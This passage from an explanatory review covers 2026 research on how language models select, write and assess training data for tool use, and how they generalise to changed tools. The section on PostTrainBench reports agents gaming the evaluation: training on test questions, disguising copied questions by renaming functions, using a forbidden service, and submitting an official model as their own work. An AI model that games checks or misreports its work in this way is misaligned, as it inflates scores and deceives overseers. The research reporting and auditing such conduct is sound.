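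Yang and colleagues tried this by prompting alone on models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and concluded that prompting doesn't produce reliable self-assessment. Many models were overconfident, and the Qwen3 models predicted success on nearly every problem. They measured decision quality by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible decisions. A model that always predicts success scores zero on the other decision, so its macro F1 can't exceed 0.5. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.49 and 0.53 in mathematics and between 0.42 and 0.46 in science.

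If the models in the *ToLeaP* experiment had been equally overconfident, nearly every example would have passed the threshold, and training on self-rated data would have been much the same as training on random data. Chen and colleagues found that their small models were underconfident instead. Perhaps models rate themselves more cautiously when they use a scale and have a reference answer to reproduce than when they make a yes-or-no decision. Either way, an untrained model's rating of its own ability is a weak basis for selecting data.

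Training improves a model's ability to predict which questions it can solve. Yang and colleagues trained six models using RL, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The models' macro F1 rose to between 0.75 and 0.89 in mathematics and between 0.57 and 0.69 in science, and they kept about 100% of their original ability to solve the questions. Models trained with SFT on the bare labels kept an average of only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Such a model could still predict its old ability quite well after losing it, so Yang and colleagues measured every model again after training.

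The mathematics set combined school and competition problems, so a model could score well without self-knowledge by recognising which source a question came from. To check for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points of macro F1 higher than the shuffled ones, depending on the model. This shows that the models had learned something about individual questions, but for the Qwen3 models much of the improvement over prompting could have come from recognising the source. Recognising the source would be of limited use for choosing examples within a single dataset.

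A model could also learn which questions are hard for language models in general. Yang and colleagues tested this on 722 Python problems, using OLMoE, a model from a different developer, for comparison. They measured each model's success rate over 32 attempts per problem. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the correlation between a Qwen model's decision and its own success rate was between 0.22 and 0.32. The correlation between the Qwen model's decision and OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09 after they controlled for the Qwen model's own success rate. The Qwen models had therefore learned something specific to themselves, though not a great deal. They had trained only on mathematics or science, so part of the skill carried over to programming.

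### Self-assessment, loss and measured success

Yang and colleagues then used self-assessment to select training data, and compared it with random selection, a comparison missing from *ToLeaP*. They first trained the models to assess themselves on science questions, then had them judge 50,000 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. For each question, they computed how inclined the model was to hand it over. They discarded the fifth of the questions with the lowest loss and the fifth with the highest. From the rest, they picked the questions the model was most inclined to hand over and used them for SFT. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on 500 other medical questions.

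| How the training questions were chosen | Qwen3-1.7B, 2,500 questions | Qwen3-1.7B, 5,000 questions | Qwen3-4B, 2,500 questions | Qwen3-4B, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40% | 45% | 43% | 43% |
| At random from the middle band | 41% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| Lowest loss | 41% | 43% | 49% | 51% |
| By self-assessment, within the middle band | 43% | 45% | 57% | 56% |

For the 4B model, self-assessment beat random choice from the same band by 12 or 13 points, so the band alone can't explain the result. Training on all 50,000 questions gave only 48%. Every run was capped at 2,000 training steps, so the model could repeat a small set more often than the full pool, but this was equally true of the random subsets. For the 1.7B model, self-assessment was no better than random choice with 5,000 questions, and its lead of two or three points with 2,500 could easily be chance in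 a test of 500 questions.

Choosing the hardest questions, those with the highest loss, was harmful. After training on 2,500 of them, the 1.7B model's score fell to 27%, compared with 40% before any training on the medical questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method picks too many noisy or unlearnable examples. For the 4B model, choosing the questions with the lowest loss was the best of the simpler methods.

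Chen and colleagues kept examples that a model judged it could do, while Yang and colleagues favoured those it judged it couldn't. Both report gains for at least some models. The two methods differ less than they appear to, because Yang and colleagues had already removed the questions with the most improbable answers, and SFT gave the model the correct answers anyway. Yang and colleagues' rule would be riskier in RL, because if a model has almost no chance of solving the selected tasks, most groups of attempts will contain only failures.

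For RL, a developer can instead measure the success rate by running the task several times. This needs no introspection, but it needs a program or reference answer to check the result, and the estimate is noisy. A model will succeed in all of eight attempts at a task with $p = 0.95$ about two times in three, and so appear to have fully mastered it. Five attempts at a task with $p = 0.2$ produce at least one success 67% of the time, so Yang and colleagues' rule for mathematics would usually label such a task as solvable. With tools, the developer must also restore the database or file system before every attempt.

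Self-assessment takes much less compute to apply. A trained Qwen3-4B needed about 151 tokens per question to reach a decision, without writing an answer. In mathematics its macro F1 was 0.80, slightly ahead of the 0.78 that Yang and colleagues got by generating five answers and checking how well they agreed. But training the model to assess itself requires measuring success rates first, and measuring them again if the model changes much. The method is therefore most useful for filtering a large pool before training, since during RL the model's attempts already provide the success rate. Yang and colleagues compared their method with selection by loss and random selection, but not with selection by measured success rates, so it is still unclear whether self-assessment or measured success rates pick better training data.

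### Choosing a task for what it leads to

A success rate describes how difficult a task is now, but not what practice on it would be worth. An agent that learns to recover from an error in a calendar tool may also become better at using a weather tool, and that benefit appears nowhere in its success rate on the calendar task. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) set out what an ideal choice would take into account. In simplified form, the value of training on task $m$ next is

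$$V(m) = w_m \Delta_m + \sum_{m' \neq m} w_{m'} \Delta_{m'} + F$$

where $w$ is the importance of a task, $\Delta$ is the expected change in performance on it, and $F$ is the effect on what the learner can gain from later training. Choosing the task on which the learner will improve most is the best policy if all tasks matter equally, practice on one doesn't affect the others, and it makes no difference to later learning. These conditions rarely hold when one network learns many tasks.

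Pappalardo and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to estimate the missing parts. The learner was a separate, much smaller network, trained by RL on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game that involves gathering materials, making equipment and fighting creatures. Before training began, the researchers gave Gemini descriptions of the game, the goals and the learner. For every pair of goals, it estimated whether learning one would help with the other. It also estimated which goals the learner should master before practice on a harder one was likely to help. The training program combined these estimates with the learner's measured success on each goal and how fast that success had recently been changing.

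In one set of runs, each learner was tested on a single target goal and the other goals served only as practice. After about 1.5 billion steps of play, the learner guided by Gemini's judgements reached the dungeon in 44% of test episodes, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. A learner guided only by its recent progress succeeded in 2%, 0% and 0%. On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two did equally well by the end, though the Gemini-guided learner improved sooner. A learner that practised only the target had no success on any of the four by the end.

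The wood task shows why. A learner that has never collected 64 pieces has made no measurable progress on that goal, so its own record gives no reason to favour one practice task over another. Gemini's judgements linked the goal to collecting smaller amounts of wood. The learner practised those first and shifted to the full amount as it became reliable at collecting the smaller ones.

These figures are averages over five runs that varied widely. The quality of Gemini's judgements may also matter less than it seems, because some of the benefit remained when Pappalardo and colleagues randomly swapped the goals in its map of which goal helps which. However, in the successful runs with the scrambled map, the map still happened to favour a useful preliminary goal. When all 256 goals counted equally, the advantage was modest, and it lasted to the end of training only for a version of the learner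 that could use behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another. That version reached an average success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% without Gemini's help. Gemini also made its judgements only once, and for a different learner. A model that chose its own data would have to keep revising its judgements as it improved.

The same runs included a curriculum that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty, where $p(1-p)$ is highest. When all goals counted equally, it did worse than the curriculum based on recent progress for both versions of the learner. A goal that depends largely on luck may stay at a success rate of 50% however long the learner practises it. A curriculum based on difficulty would keep choosing that goal, while one based on progress would switch to others.

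## Can a model write its own tool-use training tasks?

A model can write its own training tasks. In early 2026, a small model trained on tasks it wrote itself learned to write short tool calls about as well as copies of it trained on public datasets. People still designed the reward, the checks and the task format. Larger models can now run the whole training of a smaller model, and the result sometimes beats the developer's official version on simple tool calls.

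### Calls that make text easier to predict

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *Toolformer* (2023). They gave a few example calls for each tool to GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters, and had it insert its own calls into ordinary text. They then ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the text after the call easier for the model to predict.

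Suppose a text contains the sentence "The 18 seats cost £1,206, or £67 each." Just before the £67, the model might insert a calculator call for 1206 ÷ 18, which returns 67. The filter judges a call at position $i$ by a weighted loss over the words $x_i, \dots, x_n$ that follow:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Here $z$ is whatever the researchers put in front of the text, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, and the weights $w$ shrink to zero within five tokens, so only the words right after the call count. With $c$ for the call, $r$ for its result and $\varnothing$ for no call at all, the call survives if

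$$\min\big(L_i(\varnothing),\, L_i(c)\big) - L_i(c, r) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. If the loss is 2.4 with no call, 2.2 with the call alone and 0.5 with the result, the gain is 1.7, and the call would pass a threshold of 1. The comparison with the bare call is there because a division by 18 already hints that a price per seat is coming, whatever the calculator returns.

This filter doesn't need people to label the calls, but it favours calls whose results agree with the text, even when the text is wrong. If the writer had miscalculated and put £76, the filter would probably have dropped the correct call. The model also inserted calls for each tool separately, so its training data included no examples in which one tool's result fed into another.

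Gao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Confucius*, trained LLaMA-7B to handle requests that need several tools. They wrote seed examples by hand for 110 tools and had ChatGPT write more requests and answers, which gave 72,000 examples with an average of 4.7 steps. Training had three stages of rising difficulty. The first provided only the tools that a request needed, the second mixed them with others from the same category, and the third mixed them with easily confused tools that a search program retrieved.

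After each pass through the data, Gao and colleagues measured the learner's perplexity on the reference answers, which is higher when the learner assigns them lower probability. ChatGPT then wrote new examples modelled on those with the highest perplexity. Perplexity measures uncertainty and doesn't count mistakes. Like the loss, it is high when the reference answer is garbled, so the method could multiply bad examples. The printed formula also scales perplexity by the length of the request instead of the answer. Unless that is a misprint, long answers to short requests would look harder than they are. The learner played only a small part in writing the tasks, since it influenced which kinds of examples ChatGPT wrote more of but wrote none itself.

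### A generator and a solver

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) used no outside writer for the tasks. They made two copies of one model, a generator that writes tasks and a solver that practises on them, and trained each with GRPO. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, so "zero data" in the paper means only that they gave it no existing tool-use tasks.

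The software starts each task by drawing a random specification, which sets the domain (one of 32, such as insurance or vehicle control), the number of tools on offer and the number of calls the answer needs. About 82% of specifications need one call and the rest need two. The generator then writes a user's request, descriptions of the tools and the correct call or calls. In the first round, it produced one-sentence requests with a single tool and two parameters. By the third, it could write a request for a flight and a hotel with five constraints, two tools and eleven parameters.

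The generator earns reward for output that the software can parse, and for a reference call that names a tool on the list, includes every required parameter and uses values that appear in the request. The solver, acting as a judge, also rates from 1 to 5 how well the request and the call fit together. The reward for difficulty comes from eight attempts by the solver. With $\hat p$ as the share of attempts that match the reference call, and $d$ as the distance from $\hat p$ to the band between 0.25 and 0.75, the reward is

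$$r_{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.25 \leq \hat p \leq 0.75 \\ \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{d^2}{2 \times 0.12^2}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task earns the full point if the solver gets it right in two to six of eight attempts. The score is the same across this range because a success rate measured over only eight attempts is noisy. A task solved once or seven times earns 0.58, and one solved all eight times earns 0.11. A task that is never solved earns nothing, since it may be impossible or its reference answer may be wrong.

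After 50 training steps, the researchers freeze the generator and have it write 10,000 tasks. Software removes near-duplicates. The solver then attempts each remaining task several times, and a filter keeps the task only if the solver's answers consistently match the generator's. The filter can't distinguish a wrong reference answer from a hard task, so it discards some of both. From the tasks that pass, the software picks 2,000 with a balance of domains and difficulty and orders them from easy to hard.

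The solver then trains on these for 50 steps. Its reward follows the partial credit of Qian and colleagues, with half the weight on parameter values. Unnecessary calls lower the score, and one extra call cuts it by a fifth. The tools exist only as descriptions, so the solver's calls can't be run, and the reward depends on how closely they match the generator's. The improved solver is then used to set the difficulty for the generator's next round. The main experiments ran for three rounds.

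### Self-written tasks against public datasets

Acikgoz and colleagues tested the solver on five benchmarks that compare tool calls with reference answers. Its average accuracy rose from 24.85% to 47.84%. They also trained the same starting model on four public collections of tool-use examples: xLAM, Hammer, ToolACE and the data from *ToolRL*. The last two columns below are calculated from the individual scores. For the self-trained model, these average 47.3%, slightly below the published 47.84%.

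| Training data | Examples | Seal-Tools | Average of the other four tests | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.3% | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 69.1% | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Hammer | 210,000 | 68.7% | 37.5% | 43.7% |
| ToolACE | 12,000 | 67.0% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| ToolRL data | 4,000 | 72.8% | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Self-written | 0 existing | 83.0% | 38.4% | 47.3% |

The self-trained model comes first overall because of its score on Seal-Tools. On each of the other four tests, a model trained on at least one of the public datasets scores higher, and the models trained on ToolACE and the ToolRL data have slightly higher averages across those four. The paper has no error analysis over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The self-written tasks therefore appear to have matched the public datasets.

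Even that match may partly reflect the training method. Acikgoz and colleagues describe the comparison models as supervised fine-tuned, whereas the solver learned by RL. *ToLeaP* had the same problem when it compared a model trained by DPO with one trained by SFT. Running RL on the public datasets for the same number of steps would show how much depends on who wrote the tasks. Language models also wrote much of the public data that the paper calls human-annotated, including ToolACE, in pipelines that people had designed, so the contrast with human data is less sharp than the paper suggests.

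The team also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 47.84% |
| Reward of 1 inside the difficulty band and 0 outside | 44.10% |
| No reward for difficulty | 43.54% |
| Generator never trained | 41.65% |
| One set of weights for both roles | 30.42% |

With an untrained generator, the solver still gained 16.8 points, almost three-quarters of the full improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on self-written tasks, and adapting those tasks to the solver added about six points. Without those six points, the model does worse than it would with training on any of the four public datasets. Using one set of weights for both the generator and the solver hurt performance far more than leaving the generator untrained. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, since the generator has to explore many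 tasks while the solver has to be exact.

Larger models gained much less. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B each improved by between four and five points, and the trained 3B Qwen model finished less than a point ahead of the trained 1.5B one. When the team extended training to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B model was still improving slowly after the fifth. The suggested explanation is that the generator and solver start with the same knowledge, so once the solver can do the tasks the generator is able to write, neither can learn anything new from the other. Consistent with this, the 1.5B model did better after three rounds of self-training followed by SFT on outside data from ToolACE than after either alone.

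### Redesigning the environment after each round

A model can also change the program that produces its tasks. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B on a puzzle that involves no tools. The model must plan routes for several pieces across a grid so that each reaches its goal without colliding with another or falling into a hole. A piece may wait for another to pass. For each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10, three settings control the training data: the share of examples with that grid size, the density of holes and the share of those examples that require a wait.

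After each round of RL, the model received a count of its failures on a fixed validation set, by type and grid size, and wrote the settings for the next 4,000 training examples. All the training examples had two pieces, while the problems in the final test had three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of valid plans.

| Training | 3 pieces | 4 pieces | 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
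| One random group of settings | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Settings redesigned by the untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Settings redesigned by the model in training | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| The same, with full details of the RL method in the prompt | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The model in training was better at designing training tasks than its untrained original. At first the untrained model used only grids of 6×6 or smaller. The model in training kept all eight sizes but gave 10×10 grids only 5% of the examples, and later 3%, and moved some practice to 7×7 grids, where it could still learn.

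The result is fragile. When the prompt also fully described the reward and the training settings, the redesigned environments did worse than the random one. In another version, the model wrote a summary of its reasoning for the next round, then followed that summary even where it conflicted with the new failure counts. Chen, Li and their co-workers compared six versions of the prompt and adopted the one that scored highest on the same test problems, which probably inflates the final figures. Their tables include no settings designed by an expert, so they don't show whether the model would design better ones than a person. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score lower in the paper, but they only solved puzzles and didn't design any environments.

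### Agents that train another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the model far more of the work. An agent (a model in a harness with file, shell and web tools) receives a small base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100 processor. It gets no starter code or training data. It must find or make the data, choose a method, run the training and submit the result. The study uses four base models and seven benchmarks, including one of the simplest parts of BFCL, where each request needs a single function call.

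In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a base version of Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It started with 203,178 examples, but training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7% of the problems. With 30,000 examples, the model solved 37.3%, and the agent finished with less than an hour left.

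The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the combinations, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models. The base models scored 7.5% by themselves, but 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right form.

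The agents did best on tool calling. Opus 4.6 raised the average BFCL score from 1.5% to 75.9%, compared with 85.0% for the official models. Worked examples alone had barely changed the score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official release, which its developers had trained specifically for tool use. However, the agents trained these models for one narrow test, while the official models must also handle many other tasks. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 18 points for Opus 4.6 on BFCL.

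By November 2026 the gap had narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for newer agents training a small base model whose official version averages 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's average from 4.5% to 36.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%. On BFCL, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% against the official 84%, but Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Kimi K3 scored zero, despite doing well in school mathematics. In creative writing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.6% against the official 49.2%. Human-built training is therefore still better overall, although agents can sometimes beat it on single tool calls.

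These agents mostly downloaded public function-calling datasets instead of writing their own data, and the rules barred them from using OpenAI's models to generate more. Every agent relied on SFT. Only Claude models tried RL, always as a second stage. Later systems give the agent more structure. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), one of them keeps a tree of alternative attempts at preparing data, and another uses diagnostic reports on the trained model to decide what data to generate next. RSI-Dojo itself produces practice tasks in post-training, so that a model can learn to do this work from recorded attempts.

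### What people still decide

None of these systems is fully autonomous in generating and selecting training material suited to its own current ability. In *PostTrainBench*, the agent trains a different, much smaller model. In the other four, the learner influences its own training data, but within limits that people set.

| System | What the model decides | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Where to insert calls, and with what arguments | Tools, example calls, source text, filter |
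| Confucius | Which examples ChatGPT should imitate, through its perplexity | Tools, seed examples, order of the three stages |
| Tool-R0 | Requests, tool descriptions, reference calls | Domains, task format, reward formulas, filters, number of rounds |
| From Trainee to Trainer | Three settings for each grid size | Task generator, reward, validation set, number of examples |
| PostTrainBench | Data, training method, when to stop | Base model, target benchmark, scoring, time limit |

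In every case people decide whether to train, and only the last system lets a model decide when to stop. The agents judged this poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours, although they were allowed ten and longer runs tended to score higher. The self-trained solver's rounds, by contrast, continued on schedule after the smaller models had stopped improving, and the researchers needed outside benchmarks to see this.

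### How self-made data goes wrong

A checker that makes the same mistake as the generator will accept a wrong answer. Suppose the generator writes the request "Remind Ana to send the report before Friday" and a reference call that sets the reminder for Friday, which is too late. The tool exists, no parameter is missing and the word "Friday" appears in the request. If the solver makes the same mistake in only some attempts, the task looks usefully difficult. The solver is a copy of the same model, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks passed the checks but taught the solver little. They call such cases infrequent without giving a count, and they don't report how many of the 2,000 selected tasks had a wrong reference call.

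Self-written data can also become too uniform. The same team found, though they give no figures, that a generator with only general instructions kept producing similar tasks, so the software specifies a domain and a number of tools. In their measurements, the text of the self-written tasks resembled the five benchmarks more closely and more evenly than that of the other datasets. But people had drawn up the list of domains, and had set the number of tools per task to mimic evaluation benchmarks, so the generator alone doesn't explain the similarity.

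One of the checks narrows the data further by requiring every value in a reference call to appear in the user's request, apart from trivial ones such as true or false. The umbrella question would fail on two values: the date, which the request gives as 8 December but the tool needs as 2026-12-08, and Lyon, which appears only in the calendar's reply. The rule excludes invented values, but also any task in which one call depends on the result of another. The solver therefore gets no practice with these dependencies, which are the main thing that makes long tasks hard.

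Reward exploitation is better measured, because Rank and colleagues had a language model audit each run's code and data. In the later part of their evaluation, the auditor flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Opus 4.6, which received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, copied test questions into its training script and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, apparently because the website that hosts them labels them as training data. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 89% should come from a run that passed the audit, though the auditor can make mistakes.

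One violation looks more like forgetting than cheating. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training attempts, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context.

In another case, Opus 4.6 looked up by number which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data to match their patterns. The puzzle-solving model also used its failures to redesign its environment, but its final test used problems with more pieces, which had played no part in the failure reports. The BFCL questions that Opus 4.6 looked up would also decide the final score. An agent that makes its own data therefore needs feedback from one set of questions and a final score from another set that it can't access.

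Rank and colleagues' results give limited support to the correlation they see between capability and rule-breaking. The top-scoring agent was also the worst offender, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. Kimi K2.5, which averaged only 10.3%, broke the rules on four benchmarks and once submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work.

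## Why do tool-trained models fail on tools they have not seen?

A model trained on a fixed set of tools can learn habits that work only with those tools. It may associate an action with a tool's name and ignore the description, copy a value from the request without checking the format, or repeat the order of steps it practised. These habits cause no errors until a tool changes. The clearest evidence for these habits comes from a 2026 experiment that altered twelve tools in controlled ways. Chen and colleagues also used a test to demonstrate poor generalisation, but it provides much weaker evidence because their tool-trained model scored almost the same as its base model.

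### ToolLLaMA on a newer base

Chen and colleagues rebuilt ToolLLaMA, the 2023 model trained on ToolBench, with Llama-3.1-8B in place of LLaMA-2. The rebuilt model failed on 86.62% of RoTBench cases, although the call format and instructions matched its training data, and on 22.91% of Seal-Tools cases. They report that it also failed on 25.7% of 70 BFCL cases with tools from RapidAPI, the marketplace that supplied the training tools. They argue that a person who had mastered 16,000 tools would have developed a systematic way of learning new ones.

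The paper's RapidAPI figures are inconsistent. It reports 28 failures in 70 cases, which is 40%, but gives the failure rate as 25.7%, which would be 18 failures. Even if 18 is right, a sample of 70 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 17% to 37%. The paper also doesn't report whether anyone checked that these tools were missing from the training data.

The RoTBench failure rate is high mainly because the test is hard. Four of its five task sets have distorted tool and parameter names, and GPT-4o fills in the parameter values wrongly about 64% of the time on average. The rebuilt ToolLLaMA averages 89%, close to the published failure rate, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 88% without any ToolBench training. The two models are just as close on other tests. The RoTBench and Seal-Tools rows below are averages over each benchmark's task sets.

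| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rebuilt ToolLLaMA | Original ToolLLaMA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn summary | 84.75% | 84.98% | 0% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 6.88% | 7.25% | 0% |
| RoTBench, filling in values | 11.8% | 11.4% | 24.3% |
| Seal-Tools, parameter F1 | 79.6% | 79.7% | 2.3% |
| API-Bank | 44.48% | 44.68% | not tested |

In each BFCL category that has 200 single-turn tasks, the scores of the rebuilt model and its base model differ by one or two tasks. The failures that Chen and colleagues attribute to poor generalisation are therefore about as common in the base model, which never trained on ToolBench.

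The original ToolLLaMA shows that strong training on this data can have large effects, both good and bad. Despite its older base, it fills in RoTBench's values correctly twice as often as the rebuilt version, but it does very badly on benchmarks that expect a different call format, while the rebuilt version does not. Training did change how the rebuilt version writes plans. On T-Eval, it scores 63% for plans written as text, against 82% for its base, and 75% for plans in a structured format, against 60%. But the simplest reading of the table is that the training had little effect on tool calls. If so, the model gained hardly any new skill to transfer, and the test can't show that a skill failed to transfer.

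### What a transfer test needs

To measure transfer, a researcher needs four scores: the model's results before and after training, on tools from the training data and on new ones. If $B$ is a score before training and $T$ a score after it, the share of the improvement that carries over is

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{seen}} - B_{\text{seen}}}$$

If training raises a model's score from 40% to 80% on the tools it practised with and from 40% to 60% on new ones, half of the gain has carried over. We can't calculate this share for the rebuilt ToolLLaMA. It gained about 0.2 points on BFCL, which measures the gain on new tools, but its gain on practised tools is unknown because Chen and colleagues describe it as expert on ToolBench without giving a score.

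The two sets of tasks should also be equally difficult, or a harder set will look like a failure to generalise. The format of the calls should stay the same, so that the scoring software doesn't reject a correct call. Someone also has to check that the model did not see the new tools in training.

Requests, like tools, can be seen or unseen in training, so *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) tests all four combinations. A model can choose a worse tool because it has seen the request before. For example, the training data might pair a question about restaurants and their cuisines with a general web search because no better tool is available. If a restaurant directory is added during testing, a model that has memorised the pairing will still choose the web search.

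Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can even make tool choice worse. In one experiment, four small models were trained on examples that each needed a single tool, then tested on choosing the right tool from a handful of similar ones. Mistral-7B chose correctly 45.33% of the time before training and 18.28% afterwards, although the share of its answers in a valid format rose slightly, to 99.25%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 40.52% to 48.09% on tool choice, but its accuracy on parameter names fell from 60.71% to 42.67%. Phi-3.5, which has about three billion parameters, improved on every measure.

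These scores combine all four kinds of test, so they don't isolate unseen tools. Some test requests also had no suitable tool, which was never the case in the single-tool examples. A model trained only on those examples would probably have called a tool anyway.

### Copying a value without checking it

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the BFCL failures to shortcut learning, which means relying on a surface pattern that works in training but fails when conditions change. In their example, a model copies a value from the request into a parameter without checking it or converting it to the format the tool requires. For the umbrella question, it would send the forecast tool "8 December" instead of "2026-12-08".

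A model can keep copying values straight from the request after any amount of training on the wrong data. If every training request already gives the date in the required form, copying the date and converting it produce the same call and the same loss, so training doesn't favour converting, the more general method. Only testing the model on a tool with a different format shows which method it has learned. The self-written tasks of Tool-R0 carry this risk, since nearly all their values come straight from the request.

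The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper gives no count of these errors. It also describes the behaviour in models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Since that base model fails about as often as the rebuilt ToolLLaMA, the habit may predate the ToolBench training. Comparing the two models' errors on the same 70 cases would have helped settle this. When Chen and colleagues added a human-written line of reasoning to the prompt, the model got more than half of the failed cases right, but it then began copying from that reasoning too.

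### Twelve tools and a fictional directory

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better basis for comparison. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT and another by RL, using GRPO. Both learned to answer questions about places in Beijing with twelve tools. The places' names and phone numbers were random strings, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and the training and test places were different. The 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks each needed one to six steps.

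Three of the tools formed a loop. One turned a place's name into coordinates, another turned coordinates into a phone number, and the third turned a phone number back into a name. To get from a name to a phone number, the model had to find the coordinates first. Other tools gave ticket prices, districts and distances.

Both kinds of training raised accuracy on the unchanged test, from about 29% to 82% with SFT and 91% with RL. Lv and colleagues then changed one aspect of the test at a time. In many of the tests they altered a single tool, and they repeated each of these tests with two or three different tools. The table gives averages over those repeats, measured at the end of training.

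| What changed | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Small addition to the tool's name | 29.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% |
| Name replaced by a random identifier | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name with a different function | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Different discount rate in the description | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
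| Order of the tools reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| All tools and requests moved to a medical setting | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Irrelevant detail added to the request | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |

With 880 tasks, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. When only one tool has changed, an average over the whole test also understates the drop in performance, because many tasks never use that tool.

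### Names that override descriptions

Renaming a tool does not harm a model that chooses tools by their descriptions. New names barely affected the RL-trained model. The SFT-trained model usually handled synonyms, but a trivial edit to a name could lower its accuracy more than a complete rewrite. Its accuracy was 78.5% when `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, but only 66.9% when the same tool became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`. With that second name, 17% of its calls were invalid.

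The model had probably written the tool's original name so often that, after the opening `get_`, it completed that name instead of the new one. In one recorded failure, the tool `search_map_coordinates` had been renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`. The SFT-trained model called the old name, received an error, then made up the missing coordinates and passed them to the distance tool.

When random identifiers such as `Tool_r6t7` replace tool names, the model has only the description to go on. The SFT-trained model lost 17 points on average and the RL-trained model lost five. The model lost seven points even before training, so meaningful names help in general, and some of the loss is unrelated to the training tools.

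The most damaging change to a single tool was to keep its familiar name but change its function. For example, the new description of `calculate_distance_by_coords` said it only returned the distance from Beijing to Shanghai, to test the connection. A new tool with an unfamiliar name performed the original function. In one failure, a trained model correctly described `calculate_distance_by_coords` as returning a fixed distance for testing, but called it anyway and presented the result as the distance between two places in Beijing.

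The SFT-trained model called these decoys at rates of 8% to 23%, depending on the tool, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. The RL-trained model called them much less often, at rates of 0.1% to 6%, but its accuracy still fell by 23 points because it had to find and use the new tool as well as avoid the wrong one.

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with decoy tools rose over the course of both SFT and RL, although they write that robustness declines as training continues. After 200 of the 800 SFT steps, the model's accuracy on the unchanged test had risen from 29% to 66%, but its accuracy with a decoy in place of the adult-price tool was 21%, the same as before training. By step 800, accuracy with the decoy had reached 41%, still far below accuracy on the unchanged test. In RL, accuracy with the decoys rose more slowly than accuracy on the unchanged test, so the gap between the two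 grew.

### New rules and a reversed order

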